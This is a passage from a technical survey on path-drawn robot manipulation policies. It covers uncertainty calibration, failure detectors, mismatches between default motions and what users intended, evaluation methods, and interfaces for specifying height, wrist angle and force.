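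Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy's system, UPS, builds its list of options from the policy's own samples. It draws ten action sequences, predicts the outcome of each with a learned model of the scene, and has a VLM describe the outcomes. It merges identical descriptions, adds "none of the above", and uses conformal prediction to select which options to keep. If one motion remains, the robot carries it out, and if several options remain, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot requests a physical correction, because the policy can't do what the user wants.

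To deal with cases like the left-handed user, UPS has the VLM list what the user might have meant and estimate the probability of each meaning. It then judges the options under each meaning and combines the results:

*P*(option) = Σ *P*(option | meaning) × *P*(meaning | instruction)

If every sample goes to the right-hand hole but "left-handed" has some probability, "none of the above" gets some probability too. The robot can therefore be uncertain about its plan even when all its samples agree.

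UPS was calibrated on 80 cases and tested on 40 per task, half of them ambiguous. When a real arm placed a cup in one of two bins, an earlier system that chose among samples without calibration improved success by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases, or about three more successes in 20 trials. With UPS, people controlled the arm for about 6% of the steps, compared with 16% for a method that requests help when several copies of a policy disagree.

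UPS samples continuous motions but compares them using sentences that describe them. If a 5 cm lift and a 20 cm lift are both described only as "the robot puts the cup in the left bin", UPS treats them as the same option, and the robot won't ask about the height.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies conformal prediction directly to action chunks. A learned model predicts the probability that a chunk will cause a spill, and the threshold for stepping in is set using chunks that did cause spills. The chance of accepting a chunk that causes a spill is then at most the chosen level. The method only covers harms that somebody has named in advance.

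The same calculation could be used for a missing height. Suppose 99 users each draw a path and then state the height they wanted, and software records how far the policy's height was from it. For a 90% target, the software takes the 90th smallest difference, say 6 cm. When the policy next chooses 5 cm, the user probably wants something below 11 cm. If a difference of that size matters for the task, the robot asks. Because the calibration uses the heights people wanted, it can reveal errors that sampling can't when the policy's demonstrators all did the same thing.

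A guarantee can also hold but be useless because the range of answers is too wide, as with a height interval that runs from the table to the ceiling. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Segmentation for Human-to-Robot Assembly Teleoperation* (2026) reports a system that had to identify which of 22 actions was taking place. Its prediction sets contained the right action 96.5% of the time, but they held 21 actions on average.

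### What failure detectors detect

Many groups have built detectors that monitor a policy as it runs and raise an alarm. Nearly all of them are designed to detect task failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines the goal as detecting when a policy fails to complete its task.

Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, raises an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar and the sampled actions also have high entropy. It uses 10 to 50 successful rollouts to set its thresholds and needs no examples of failure. Across five tasks it caught 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful rollouts. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16% and detection to 72%.

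If a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 rollouts, the first setting gives 182 correct alarms and 280 false ones. Only 39% of the alarms would be correct, so a user might soon start ignoring them.

Rao and colleagues compared nine detectors on four policies and two simulated benchmarks, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows five of the detectors.

| Detector | What it measures | Failures caught, average | Range over eight tests |
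|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Internal features of the policy, learned from successes and failures | 68% | 23–83% |
| Bend of the sampling route | Curvature from noise to action | 66% | 40–87% |
| STAC | Agreement between successive predictions | 60% | 6–90% |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar images and high action entropy | 55% | 25–81% |
| RND-OE | Unfamiliar images alone | 40% | 20–63% |

The detector described in *SAFE* (2025) had the best average, but no method was reliable everywhere. STAC's 6% came from a policy that carried out each whole chunk before planning again, so there were no overlapping predictions to compare. The trained detectors had only 32 rollouts to learn from in this comparison, so they might do better with more.

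Setting a 10% false-alarm target also doesn't guarantee a 10% rate in practice. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, found that one standard way of setting thresholds met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. Their own detector limits both false alarms and missed failures, and gives no threshold if it can't meet both limits. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. When it gave a threshold, both limits held in every run on familiar tasks, and the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of runs on new tasks.

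Rajaprakash and colleagues try to make detectors more robust by including changed scenes and reworded instructions in the training and calibration data. With π0 on a real arm, this raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54. That is still below the 0.73 that raising an alarm on every rollout would have scored.

These detectors can sometimes catch a robot departing from the user's instruction. In one of Podolinsky and colleagues' examples, a robot was told to put a bowl in the left compartment of a drainer, and the alarm came before it dropped the bowl in the right-hand one. But in Rao and colleagues' tests, a policy misinterpreted the instruction and, without hesitating, turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the correct one. The bend measure stayed low throughout.

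Karnik and colleagues built a monitor that reads a policy's written reasoning. It caught 86.4% of the driving model's incorrect reasoning and falsely flagged 10.3% of its correct reasoning. But this kind of monitor checks only what a policy writes, and their robot arm often didn't act on what it wrote.

None of these detectors is designed to flag behavior that conflicts with a preference the user left unstated. If carrying a mug by its rim counts as a success, as it does in HAMSTER's scoring, a detector calibrated on successful rollouts will classify that grip as normal.

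Different labels could change that. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) has people watch a robot and stop any motion they consider unsafe, then calibrates a warning system on those decisions. The experiments used flying robots, but users could likewise stop an arm whenever it did something they hadn't meant. The labels would still miss whatever people can't see in time, such as a grip that is slightly too firm.

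## Whether the defaults match what the user intended

We can't tell whether a completion is unwanted without knowing what the user wanted, and users often haven't decided. Someone who draws a path from a cup to a shelf may want the handle to face left when the cup arrives. They probably haven't chosen a maximum tilt, but they would object if the water spilled. They almost certainly don't care where the robot's elbow goes.

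For each unspecified dimension, the user may want a specific value, may only want to avoid some values, or may not care. A researcher should measure mismatch differently in each case. For the handle, the mismatch is the difference between the final angle and the intended one. For the tilt, the researcher only needs to check whether the cup stayed within an acceptable range. For the elbow, there is nothing to measure, and counting odd positions as mismatches would make the robot look worse than it is.

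The table sorts some dimensions of three tasks in this way. The entries are guesses about a typical user.

| Task | May have a definite value for | Would object to | Probably doesn't care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a full cup | Direction of the handle at the end | Tilting past about 7°, or covering 60 cm in under 1.4 s | Elbow position, exact height over an empty table |
| Carrying the cup past a laptop | Which side of the laptop to pass | Any height that puts the cup over the laptop | Exact height once the cup is clear |
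| Pressing a doorbell | Number of rings | Holding the button for half a minute, or cracking it | Wrist angle, route to the button |

The limits for the full cup come from the earlier spill example, where the water just reaches the rim when the 60 cm trip takes 1.4 seconds. A user would accept almost any slower trip.

The laptop is a harder case because the user may not realise that there is a choice to make. The camera is again 80 cm above the table, and the ray through one pixel on the drawn line reaches the table 80 cm away horizontally. A closed laptop lies there, with its near edge 70 cm away horizontally. If the robot carries the cup 5 cm above the table, the cup is 75 cm away and over the laptop. At a height of 20 cm, the cup is 60 cm away and in front of the laptop. Both motions produce the same line in the image. The robot has to carry the cup at least 14 cm above the table to keep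 the whole cup clear of the laptop, so a policy with a 5 cm default would carry the water over the laptop.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this hazard as an example of a common-sense constraint. The system builds a 3D map of the scene and asks a language model which situations would be unsafe there. A filter then changes any command that would lead to an unsafe situation.

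Users have much less reason to object to the defaults when the task is ringing a doorbell, because the button fixes where the finger must end up and most ways of getting there are fine. But a user who has agreed with a friend on two short rings wants a specific number and length of presses, and their drawing could look exactly like anyone else's.

### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about defaults has four premises:

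1. Many motions fit the drawing.
2. The policy chooses among them according to its training data.
3. Those data need not reflect this user's wishes.
4. The user learns of the choice too late to change it.

If all four conditions hold for a task, the robot may do something the user would have refused if given the chance. The argument doesn't establish how often this happens.

The obvious objection to the first premise, that real scenes remove most of the options, works well for position at the two ends of a path but much less well for height in between, wrist angle and speed. The gripper has to meet the cup where the cup is, and it can't pass through the table. But scenes rule out impossible motions much more reliably than unwelcome ones. Nothing physical stops the robot from carrying a cup over a laptop or handing over a knife blade-first. RT-Trajectory gives the objection some support, since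 adding heights to the sketch made no difference to success at placing fruit or folding a towel. However, equal success rates don't show that the policies with and without heights moved in the same way.

Training data don't settle everything a drawn path leaves unspecified. Engineers write some of the rules, such as a fixed speed limit, and a policy can produce motions unlike any single demonstration, as RT-Trajectory did when it reached down for the bottle. But neither makes the defaults much more likely to match what the user intended. An engineer who set the speed limit last year didn't know about today's full cup, and a new motion is no more likely to suit the user just because it is new. These exceptions only require changing "training data" in the premise to "training data and built-in rules".

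The best of the four objections is to the third premise. Demonstrators share many conventions with ordinary users, such as keeping cups upright, putting plates down gently and not waving knives about. A policy that copies demonstrators will therefore usually do what an ordinary user would want without being told. For routine tasks, I expect this to be right most of the time.

A convention gets into the data only if the demonstrations include a situation where it applies. HAMSTER's demonstrators moved toy objects into bowls, so they had no need to keep the objects level. If there was no laptop on the table, the recordings can't show that people steer around laptops when carrying water. Conventions also differ between people, as with the left-handed user in the earlier example.

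Even when the situation does appear, what people did most often isn't always what they valued most. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) tested how people infer an agent's preferences from its behavior. Participants saw an agent visit a donut shop more often than the alternative, but they considered how it planned its route and didn't simply conclude that it valued donuts most. Imitation training doesn't account for how the behavior came about, so if operators kept the gripper low because the controls made lifting awkward, the policy learns to keep it low.

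One objection to the fourth premise is that users can watch the robot and stop it. This works well when the arm is slow and the mistake is easy to undo. At 2 cm per second, an arm travels 1 cm in the half-second a person needs to react, and a user can turn a mug round if its handle faces the wrong way. It works poorly for mistakes that are hard to undo, such as a spill on a laptop or a doorbell that has already rung. Stopping can also cause the accident. An arm that brakes from 20 cm per second in a tenth of a second decelerates at 2 m/s², and the full cup spills at a steady acceleration of 1.2 m/s².

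A more general objection is that specifying everything would defeat the purpose of drawing. Gu and colleagues deliberately made their sketches coarse. If users had to enter a height, three angles, a force and a speed for every point, drawing a path would be about as much work as programming the arm.

That is a good reason not to ask the user for everything, but it doesn't show that the defaults are right. The user only needs a say over values they would object to or have already chosen. For the doorbell there may be no such values, and for the cup there may be only a limit on tilt. A drawing can also include more detail and still be manageable. Tan and colleagues draw only one subtask at a time, which leaves room for contact points and rotation arrows.

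The argument therefore holds for some dimensions of some tasks, mainly where the harm is hard to undo and the demonstrations didn't include the hazard. The usual measurements don't show how often this happens.

### A success the user would have refused

*Prism-GRPO* (2026) describes a policy that was supposed to lift a can and place it beside a pot, but sometimes pushed the pot towards the can instead. Both motions can leave the objects side by side, but a user with soup in the pot would not want it pushed. The researchers call pushing the pot a "shove-cheat" and count it separately from clean successes.

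Policies with similar success rates can also move very differently. In a simulated box-packing task from *RoboEval* (2025), π0.5 succeeded in 54% of attempts and a policy called ACT in 48%, each with a margin of error of 14 points. But π0.5 moved its grippers along paths averaging 4.6 m, compared with 1.7 m for ACT, and its motion was four times as jerky. If a robot were carrying a full cup, that difference in motion could matter far more than a six-point difference in success rate.

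*SafeManip* (2026) checks simulated rollouts against a list of safety properties. On RoboCasa365, a set of household tasks, every policy broke at least one property in 29–42% of its rollouts. Failed rollouts were riskier, but successful ones still broke a property in 0.7–4.1% of the situations where one applied. If a successful rollout contained ten such situations and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 7–34%.

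A study of robot navigation has a measure that would carry over well. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) defines a "dirty success" as an episode in which the robot reaches its goal but hits something on the way. The dirty-success rate is

*DSR* = dirty successes / all successes

For drawn paths, the equivalent would be the share of successes that the user would have rejected. Suppose policy A succeeds in 80% of attempts and users would reject a quarter of those successes, while policy B succeeds in 70% and users would reject 5% of them. Policy B then gives users an acceptable result more often than policy A, in 66.5% of attempts compared with 60%, despite its lower success rate.

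A simulator can detect a collision, but only the user can say which motions they would have refused. It therefore matters who judged the systems in this field and what they were asked to judge.

### What three evaluations asked

The researchers chose the sketches for RT-Trajectory's main tests by first trying them on a separate policy, which removed most of the evidence about whether the defaults matched what users intended. If someone's first three sketches produced motions they didn't want and the fourth worked, only the fourth appears in the results.

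The effect could be large. If each sketch had a 30% chance of working, a person with five tries would find a working one in 83% of scenes. Gu and colleagues don't report how many tries each scene took, so readers can't infer from the 2.5D policy's 67% success rate how often a newcomer's first drawing will work. The search also missed some workable scenes, since the tested policies sometimes succeeded where it had found no working sketch.

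The researchers also kept a sketch if the task succeeded, whether or not the robot moved as the person who drew it had intended. Someone could draw a high arc, watch the robot take a low route to the right place, and save the sketch as a success.

Li and colleagues had five people rank the paths produced by HAMSTER's planner and three other methods from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on 48 image-task pairs. HAMSTER's average rank was 1.40, against 2.13 for a version trained without simulated robot paths. Two methods based on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, averaged 3.41 and 3.47.

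The raters were all robot-learning researchers, and they were told to judge which path was most likely to succeed. They were well suited to judge this because they know what tends to go wrong with a robot, but their rankings don't measure which motion a user would want. The raters also saw only lines on images, which can't show how far the wrist turns. Seven of the 48 tasks involved screwing a light bulb in or out, so in those tasks a path could rank first without containing the main part of the task.

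The abstract of the MolmoAct paper reports top human-preference scores for "trajectory steering". These scores come from the votes mentioned earlier, in which people compared lines that the models had drawn, in this case from 87 written prompts. Because no user drew anything and no robot moved, the scores don't show whether a robot's motion matches what a user meant by a drawn path.

Lee and colleagues ran a second vote, this one involving motion. Ten people wrote 29 instructions for simulated scenes, and 100 people watched pairs of rollouts and chose the one that better matched the instruction. Over more than 1,500 votes, MolmoAct won 58% of its comparisons with SpatialVLA and 81% of those with OpenVLA, two other robot policies. This is the most relevant of the three evaluations because voters could see heights, grasps and speeds. But they were judging rollouts against someone else's instructions,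 and the writer might have rejected even the better of the two.

One of the 29 instructions was "Pick up the mug by the handle". Whoever wrote it cared how the robot grasped the mug, which a drawn path would have left out.

MolmoAct's test with two bowls combined a drawn line with a real robot. Its score is a good measure of whether the arm went to the bowl the user meant, but it doesn't measure whether the height, wrist angle or speed matched what the user intended.

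### Inferring what the user didn't say

If users won't specify everything and demonstrators can't anticipate everything, a robot could try to infer the missing preferences from other evidence. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) observes that people have usually been living in a room before the robot arrives, so the state of the room contains information about what they want.

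In one example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Its owner, Alice, asks it to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

The method gives each possible set of preferences a vector of weights, *θ*, and asks how likely the present state *s*<sub>0</sub> would be if Alice had those preferences:

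*P*(*s*<sub>0</sub> | *θ*) = Σ *P*(past, *s*<sub>0</sub> | *θ*)

The sum includes every sequence of past actions that could have led to *s*<sub>0</sub>. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the present state most likely, then adds them to Alice's stated goal, with a constant that sets the balance between the two.

A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose Alice has two equally short routes, one of which would break the vase. If she doesn't care, she picks at random, and if she does care, she always takes the safe one. A robot that starts out 50% sure that she cares should be 67% sure after one trip with the vase intact, and 97% sure after five. If neither route goes near the vase, the robot should stay at 50% however many trips she makes.

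One of Shah and colleagues' tests shows this limitation. The vase was nowhere near Alice's route but lay directly on the robot's, and the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more routes she could have taken, including some that would have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase.

The method can also recognise side effects that people want. In another test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot inferred that Alice was willing to use up batteries to keep the train going, so it put in the remaining battery. Simpler methods that penalise any change to the room would not do this unless the stated goal included the train.

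A robot could infer some of the values a drawn path leaves out from the state of the kitchen. If every mug on the shelf has its handle to the left, the robot has good evidence about which way to turn the next one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a spotless carpet suggests that people have chosen to walk around it.

But the state of a room shows the results of motions and little about how they were made. A laptop may be dry because nobody has spilled water on it recently, even if people often carry cups over it. Someone who always moves cups slowly leaves the kitchen in the same state as someone who moves them quickly and happens not to spill. Shah and colleagues also tested only small grid worlds in which the robot knew exactly what each action would do. When the inferred preferences conflict with the stated goal, they suggest that the robot might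 do better to ask the person than to combine the two.

More recent work relies on examples of the user's behaviour. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), an agent receives an instruction such as "Prepare an apple" along with a few unlabelled demonstrations. It chooses the preference *S* that is most probable given the demonstrations *C*, the instruction *I* and the current scene *E*:

*Ŝ* = argmax<sub>*S*</sub> *P*(*S* | *C*, *I*, *E*)

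The robot then acts as if the most probable preference were correct. The same approach could use a person's earlier corrections to fill in the height of a new path. But it ignores how uncertain the robot is. If there is a 51% chance that the person prefers a low route and a 49% chance that they prefer a high one, the robot goes low without asking.

Researchers have mostly personalised which object a robot acts on before personalising how it moves. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) helps a robot find the user's own cup among similar ones. It leaves for future work preferences about where to touch an object and which direction to approach it from, two of the things a drawn path omits.

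*LIBERO-PeRM*, a simulated benchmark published in October 2026, tests how the robot moves. It gives robots the same goal with different requirements for carrying it out, divided into constraints on the motion, choices of strategy and facts about the user. A low-level policy that uses the same default for everyone should do badly on the motion constraints, since the right motion depends on the person.

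Force is especially hard to personalise because people struggle to describe it. *TacStyle* (2026) gives the example of "apply a bit more pressure than before", which doesn't convey an exact force. It first arranges possible behaviours by how their motions differ, then uses the person's words to select one. This needed far fewer labelled preferences than training a policy to follow such phrases directly. A user could ask a robot wiping a table for "a bit more" pressure and get a definite change, but they would first have to feel or see that the default was too light.

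### How to measure the match

None of the three evaluations recorded what motion the person drawing the path intended. An experiment could record this by having people show the motion before they draw the path.

Each participant would guide the robot arm through the task by hand before seeing the policy act, so that its defaults couldn't influence them. They would repeat the motion about five times, because nobody moves exactly the same way twice. The motors would support the arm's weight, and sensors would record position, wrist angle, timing and force.

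The researchers would then ask which variations the person would accept. They could play back the motion at different heights, tilts and speeds and find where the person starts to object. A narrow range would indicate that the person had a definite value in mind, a wide range with clear limits would indicate that they object only to values outside it, and no limits would suggest that they don't care. Asking in advance is better than asking for ratings afterwards, because people tend to judge a robot relative to what they expected of it, as *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* notes. Someone who expects a clumsy robot might approve a motion that they would never have chosen.

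Next, the participant would draw the path once, without practising on the policy. The robot would perform the task ten times from that drawing, and software would compare each rollout with the guided motion at the same fractions of the path. For each dimension, the mismatch could be

*m* = |*v*<sub>robot</sub> − *v*<sub>user</sub>| / *s*

where *v*<sub>user</sub> is the average value over the person's own repetitions and *s* is their standard deviation. If someone carries the cup 20 cm up, give or take 2 cm, and the robot carries it at 5 cm, *m* is 7.5. The researchers would report this separately for height, wrist angle, force and duration, along with the share of successful rollouts that left the acceptable range.

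Some of the mismatch would come from the drawing. To isolate that part, the researchers could project the guided motion onto the camera image and give the policy that line as well. If the robot does much better with the computed line, the person's drawing caused the mismatch, but if it still carries the cup too low, the cause is the policy's default.

Comparing participants with each other would test the objection about shared conventions. If the robot's motion is about as close to a person's intention as another participant's motion for the same task, the robot's defaults follow those conventions and the remaining differences are personal. If other participants come much closer than the robot, the training data are missing something that people ordinarily take for granted.

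Guiding an arm by hand also distorts the intended motion, because a heavy arm slows people down and they may avoid wrist angles that are awkward to push it into. A handheld gripper with motion and force sensors would give more natural timings, but it might record motions that the robot can't perform. Half the participants should draw before they guide the arm, in case showing the motion changes how they draw it.

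The study would need a fair number of participants. If 6 out of 30 got a result they would have refused, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 8% to 39%. With 40 out of 200, it would be about 15% to 26%. Extra rollouts for the same person wouldn't narrow the interval much, because they mostly measure variation in the policy rather than differences between users. The tasks should include some that require care the policy's demonstrators never had reason to take, such as carrying a full cup past a laptop. A test with toys and empty cups would miss the cases where a default is most likely to be wrong.

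## Letting the user state or correct the missing dimensions

A user who dislikes a default needs a way to replace it. They could enter a height, draw the motion from a second angle, set the wrist with a slider, move the arm themselves, draw a different line or explain in words. With any of these methods, the system still has to fill the gaps between the values the user gives.

### Height marks

RT-Trajectory's drawing program interpolates between the heights a user enters, so the result depends on where the marks are. Suppose someone wants a cup to travel 60 cm in a smooth arch that peaks 20 cm above the table. If *s* is the fraction of the path completed, the intended height in centimetres is

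*h*(*s*) = 80*s*(1 − *s*)

With marks only at the two ends, linear interpolation keeps the cup on the table the whole way, 20 cm too low in the middle. A third mark at the peak cuts the largest error to 5 cm, and five evenly spaced marks cut it to 1.25 cm. A few marks are therefore enough for a simple arch.

It is hard to know what height to enter, because a photograph has no height scale. Mehta and colleagues asked 12 people to try several ways of teaching a robot, including a simplified version of RT-Trajectory. They particularly disliked entering heights and complained that "specifying the height of keypoints is not clear". They often chose wrong values, and the robot then failed to grasp the block.

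A wrong height can also put the gripper at the wrong depth. In the earlier example with a level camera, each centimetre of height error shifted the depth by 5 cm. With a camera that looks down at 45°, the same error would shift the gripper horizontally by only 1 cm.

### A second sketch from another angle

Drawing the same motion on two photographs gives depth without any numbers. Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Sketch-to-Skill*, use two cameras placed roughly at right angles. One neural network compresses each sketch into 32 numbers, and another turns the resulting 64 numbers into 20 control points in space. The path is then

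*ξ* = *WC*

where *C* contains the control points and *W* is a fixed table of weights. The weights produce a B-spline, a smooth curve on which each point is a weighted average of up to four neighbouring control points. This rounds off corners. On a 60 cm path with evenly spaced control points, the curve would miss a right-angled corner by about 0.8 cm, which rarely matters.

Disagreement between the two sketches can matter much more. Two images give four coordinates for each point, but a position in space has only three. If both cameras are level, both sketches show height, and a user might draw the peak at 20 cm in one and 14 cm in the other. Any height the network outputs will then contradict at least one sketch. When Mehta and colleagues' participants also used this method to teach the robot to pick up a block and put it in a bin, their two sketches were often misaligned.

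Yu and colleagues use the sketches to teach a skill. The robot first follows the reconstructed paths without using camera images to correct itself, and recordings of these runs are used as demonstrations to train an imitation policy. A second policy then learns by trial and error. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, plus a smaller reward for moving like the sketched motions.

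In simulation, this method reached about 96% of the performance of a similar one that used high-quality demonstrations instead of sketches. On a real arm, the imitation policy pressed a button in 80% of attempts, pressed a toaster's lever in 60%, and moved bread from the toaster to a plate in 36%. Training by trial and error raised the success rates for the lever and bread tasks to about 90% and 80%.

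The bread task took about 30,000 interactions. If each interaction is one control step, the robot moved for 67 minutes, not counting the time a person spent resetting the scene and judging each attempt.

The sketches contain no gripper actions or forces, although some tasks require a grasp. The robot learns when to close its fingers from a reward that depends mainly on finishing the task, so it could learn a grip that works but squeezes harder than the user would like. The real robot's policy can't turn the wrist, because its actions only change position and set the gripper. Two sketches therefore specify the route well but leave the wrist angle to a fixed rule.

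### Sliders for the wrist

In L2D2, the user sets the wrist angle directly. They draw a line on a tablet, select a point on it and move three sliders, one for each axis of rotation. A 3D model of the gripper turns with the sliders, because a rotation is hard to picture from three numbers. Two buttons open and close the gripper at selected points. The software changes the angles linearly from one selected point to the next.

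Linear interpolation works well for scooping cereal, where the spoon should turn steadily, but can fail for pouring. Suppose the user sets a full cup to be level at the start of a 60 cm path and tilted by 90° at the end, above the bowl. The cup starts tilting immediately and passes 7°, the spill angle in the earlier example, after less than 5 cm. The user wouldn't see this problem in the line or the two chosen angles, and has to add a second level setting just before the bowl to prevent it.

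Interpolation can also turn the wrist the long way around. If a slider runs from −180° to 180°, interpolating linearly from 170° to −170° turns the wrist 340°, although a 20° turn in the other direction would give the same final orientation.

L2D2 computes each training action as the difference between consecutive points of the drawing, so the spacing of those points, not the sliders, determines how fast the robot learns to move.

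The drawings are also training examples, so the robot doesn't simply replay the angles a user enters. Mehta and colleagues train the policy to minimise squared error, so if a user turns the spoon by 30° in one drawing and 50° in a nearly identical one, the policy will tend towards 40°.

### Moving the arm

L2D2 infers depth instead of asking the user for it. A neural network, trained on positions sampled evenly throughout the robot's workspace, converts each pixel of the drawing into a position in space. Because the training minimises squared error, the network's best prediction is the average of all the reachable positions along the pixel's ray.

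If the arm can reach from 0.7 to 1.3 m along the ray, that average is about 1.06 m, slightly beyond the midpoint because each pixel covers more space farther from the camera. A user who meant 0.8 m would get a point 26 cm too far away.

To correct this, the user watches the robot try the task and physically guides it where it goes wrong, or gives a new demonstration by remote control. The recorded positions show what depth each pixel should have for this task. Retraining the network on these positions and then converting all the old drawings again means that a correction in one place can improve the depth of many drawings.

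They next train the policy on the improved drawings and then on the physical demonstrations, because the drawings are far more numerous and would dominate if the two were mixed. The demonstrations contain information that the drawings lack, such as what to do after a failed grasp. Every drawn grasp succeeds because the software assumes that an object moves with the gripper whenever the gripper closes near it.

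In tests with expert users, 50 drawings and 10 physical demonstrations produced a better policy than drawings alone, both for pushing a bowl and for lifting a cube. For lifting, where the object's position varied more, the combination also produced a better policy than the 10 demonstrations alone.

Moving the arm specifies position and wrist angle together, so the user doesn't have to estimate distances in centimetres. In L2D2 it still doesn't specify force, because the system records only the gripper's pose and whether it is open or closed. Each demonstration also covers only one arrangement of the objects, and the policy has to work out what to do in others.

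### What the L2D2 user study found

The 12 participants, who had never used the drawing programs, taught a robot to put a block in a bin and to scoop from a bowl. They used a joystick, L2D2 and the two other drawing methods, practising each method for five minutes and giving five examples per task. With L2D2, four of the examples were drawings and one was a physical demonstration.

People could make about 20 drawings in the time they needed for 10 physical demonstrations. At that rate, L2D2's mixture of four drawings to one demonstration should take 60% as long as demonstrations alone. Mehta and colleagues report that the mixture took less than 75% as long and would save novices 20 minutes per 100 examples.

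L2D2's policies succeeded significantly more often than those from the other drawing methods on both tasks. Their success rates did not differ significantly from those of joystick teaching (*p* = 0.69 for scooping and 0.14 for the block), but with only 10 test runs per task, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Eight of the 12 participants preferred drawing to the joystick, and 11 preferred L2D2 to the other drawing methods. The first result is weak, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 90%. The second is much stronger, but it doesn't show which feature people liked.

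L2D2 had several advantages over the other drawing methods besides its sliders. It edited the photograph to show objects in new places, while the other methods required people to move the real objects before each drawing. Mehta and colleagues think this explains why people found that L2D2 took less effort. The other methods also couldn't specify rotation, which put them at a disadvantage in scooping. The researchers trained their version of RT-Trajectory on 160 demonstrations, compared with 73,000 for the original, so its failures don't show how the original would perform with the same users.

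The researchers trained each policy on everyone's combined examples, so the success rates show that novices can produce useful training data with L2D2, but not whether each person got the height or wrist angle they intended.

### Redrawing the line

A user can sometimes change a dimension that the drawing doesn't specify by changing one that it does. For example, Gu and colleagues got the apple onto the high platform by drawing a higher peak. They report that changing the sketch reproducibly altered the robot's behaviour without retraining.

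This may be because the new line matches a different set of training motions. Suppose that among demonstrations whose line climbs the image and stops, 30% are lifts and the rest are pushes. Among those whose line climbs and then comes back down, 95% are lifts, because people rarely push an object away and then pull it back. Drawing the higher peak would then raise the chance of a lift from 30% to 95%, even though the user hasn't entered a height.

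To use this deliberately, a user has to know how the policy responds to each kind of line. Gu and colleagues could learn this by trying many sketches. A newcomer who sees the apple hit the edge of the platform might just as reasonably draw the line more carefully, move its endpoint or make it straighter. They would have to experiment on the real robot, which is a poor way to learn when a mistake could spill a full cup.

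What users learn about drawing for a policy may also stop working after an update, because the new policy can respond differently to the same line. In Gu and colleagues' tests, some sketches that failed on one policy worked on another trained with a different random seed.

Redrawing the path with a higher peak can also send the gripper into a shelf above, because the robot tries to follow the new peak even if the user wanted only a little more clearance.

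### Adding words

Words can express some requirements that a drawn path can't, but the policy must be trained to link those words to motions. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) compared four kinds of detailed caption for training data, each describing a different aspect of the scene or motion. It found that the type of caption mattered as much as having captions at all.

Chen and colleagues' policy accepts the widest range of commands of the systems discussed here. They started with 38,000 ordinary task labels and used AI models to generate nearly 2 million commands, including motions, points and paths. In one test, a person watched the robot and could issue new commands at least two seconds apart. When the person could use every command style, the robot completed nearly every task.

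The best style depended on the task. Points and paths worked best with unfamiliar objects, since the policy didn't have to recognise their names. Simple motion commands, such as "move left", worked best for tasks involving spatial relations. The test was meant to find an upper limit, so it doesn't show how well a newcomer would choose between the styles.

Even a plain motion command such as "move left" specifies only a direction, so the policy has to choose a height and a destination. With an empty gripper, the arm usually moves left and down towards an object. If it is holding something, it may move left and up towards a container. If there are two objects on the left, it could go to either. Chen and colleagues describe this behavior as staying within "reasonable" actions, and it saves the user effort when the policy guesses correctly.

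A wide choice of commands also helps when something goes wrong. In one example, a planner that could only name subtasks commanded the robot four times to grasp a screw, but the robot picked up a piece of corn twice and then a mushroom twice. The planner detected each mistake but could not command the arm to move up and to the left. Across a set of multi-step tasks, planners limited to subtasks completed 64% of the steps on average, compared with 84% for planners that could choose among several styles of command.

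But commands can't make up for behaviour missing from the training data. Chen and colleagues say their method wouldn't easily work on LIBERO, where the demonstrations of each task are all very similar. If every demonstrator carried cups 5 cm above the table, labelling those demonstrations "carry it low" wouldn't teach the policy to carry cups high.

Other systems combine words with marks on the image. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes policies that can take a target's pixel coordinates along with an instruction, to make the instruction less ambiguous. *Atomic Policy* (2026) mentions GR00T 2, which combines instructions with marks for grasping and releasing. These marks clearly show which object the user means and where it should go, but a flat mark doesn't specify the height or wrist angle between those two points.

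Researchers' idea of a complete instruction may leave out those dimensions too. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, study what people leave out of instructions. They divide each step of a task into an action, an object and a destination, and calculate the share of these that an instruction mentions. "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" has two steps, so it has six parts. It omits both destinations and scores 4/6, or 67%. An instruction that includes all six scores 100%, even if it doesn't mention how high to carry the mug or which way its handle should face.

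Xu and Wu found that people compress their instructions more as tasks get longer. The policies were fairly good at working out which object a description referred to, but struggled when an instruction left out part of the task or merged several steps into one phrase. This is a problem for any interface that relies on users to mention every preference, because longer tasks have more steps to get wrong and users say less about each one.

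Users have less to specify if the system asks for words only after a failure. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a system that checks each stage of a task and, if one fails, lets the user give a correction such as "grasp the cup from the top". The system stores the correction in a skill file and can reuse it for a similar task. This correction still leaves the gripper's rotation unspecified, because a gripper pointing straight down can turn to any angle around the vertical.

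More seriously, the check can miss defaults the user doesn't want. If it counts picking up a mug by the rim as a success, the user never gets the chance to say they wanted it held by the handle.

### How closely must the robot follow?

RT-Trajectory's policy treats every part of the line alike, but Gu and colleagues note that a user may want the robot to follow the line more strictly near a fragile object. Elsewhere, the user may be happy for it to take a shortcut.

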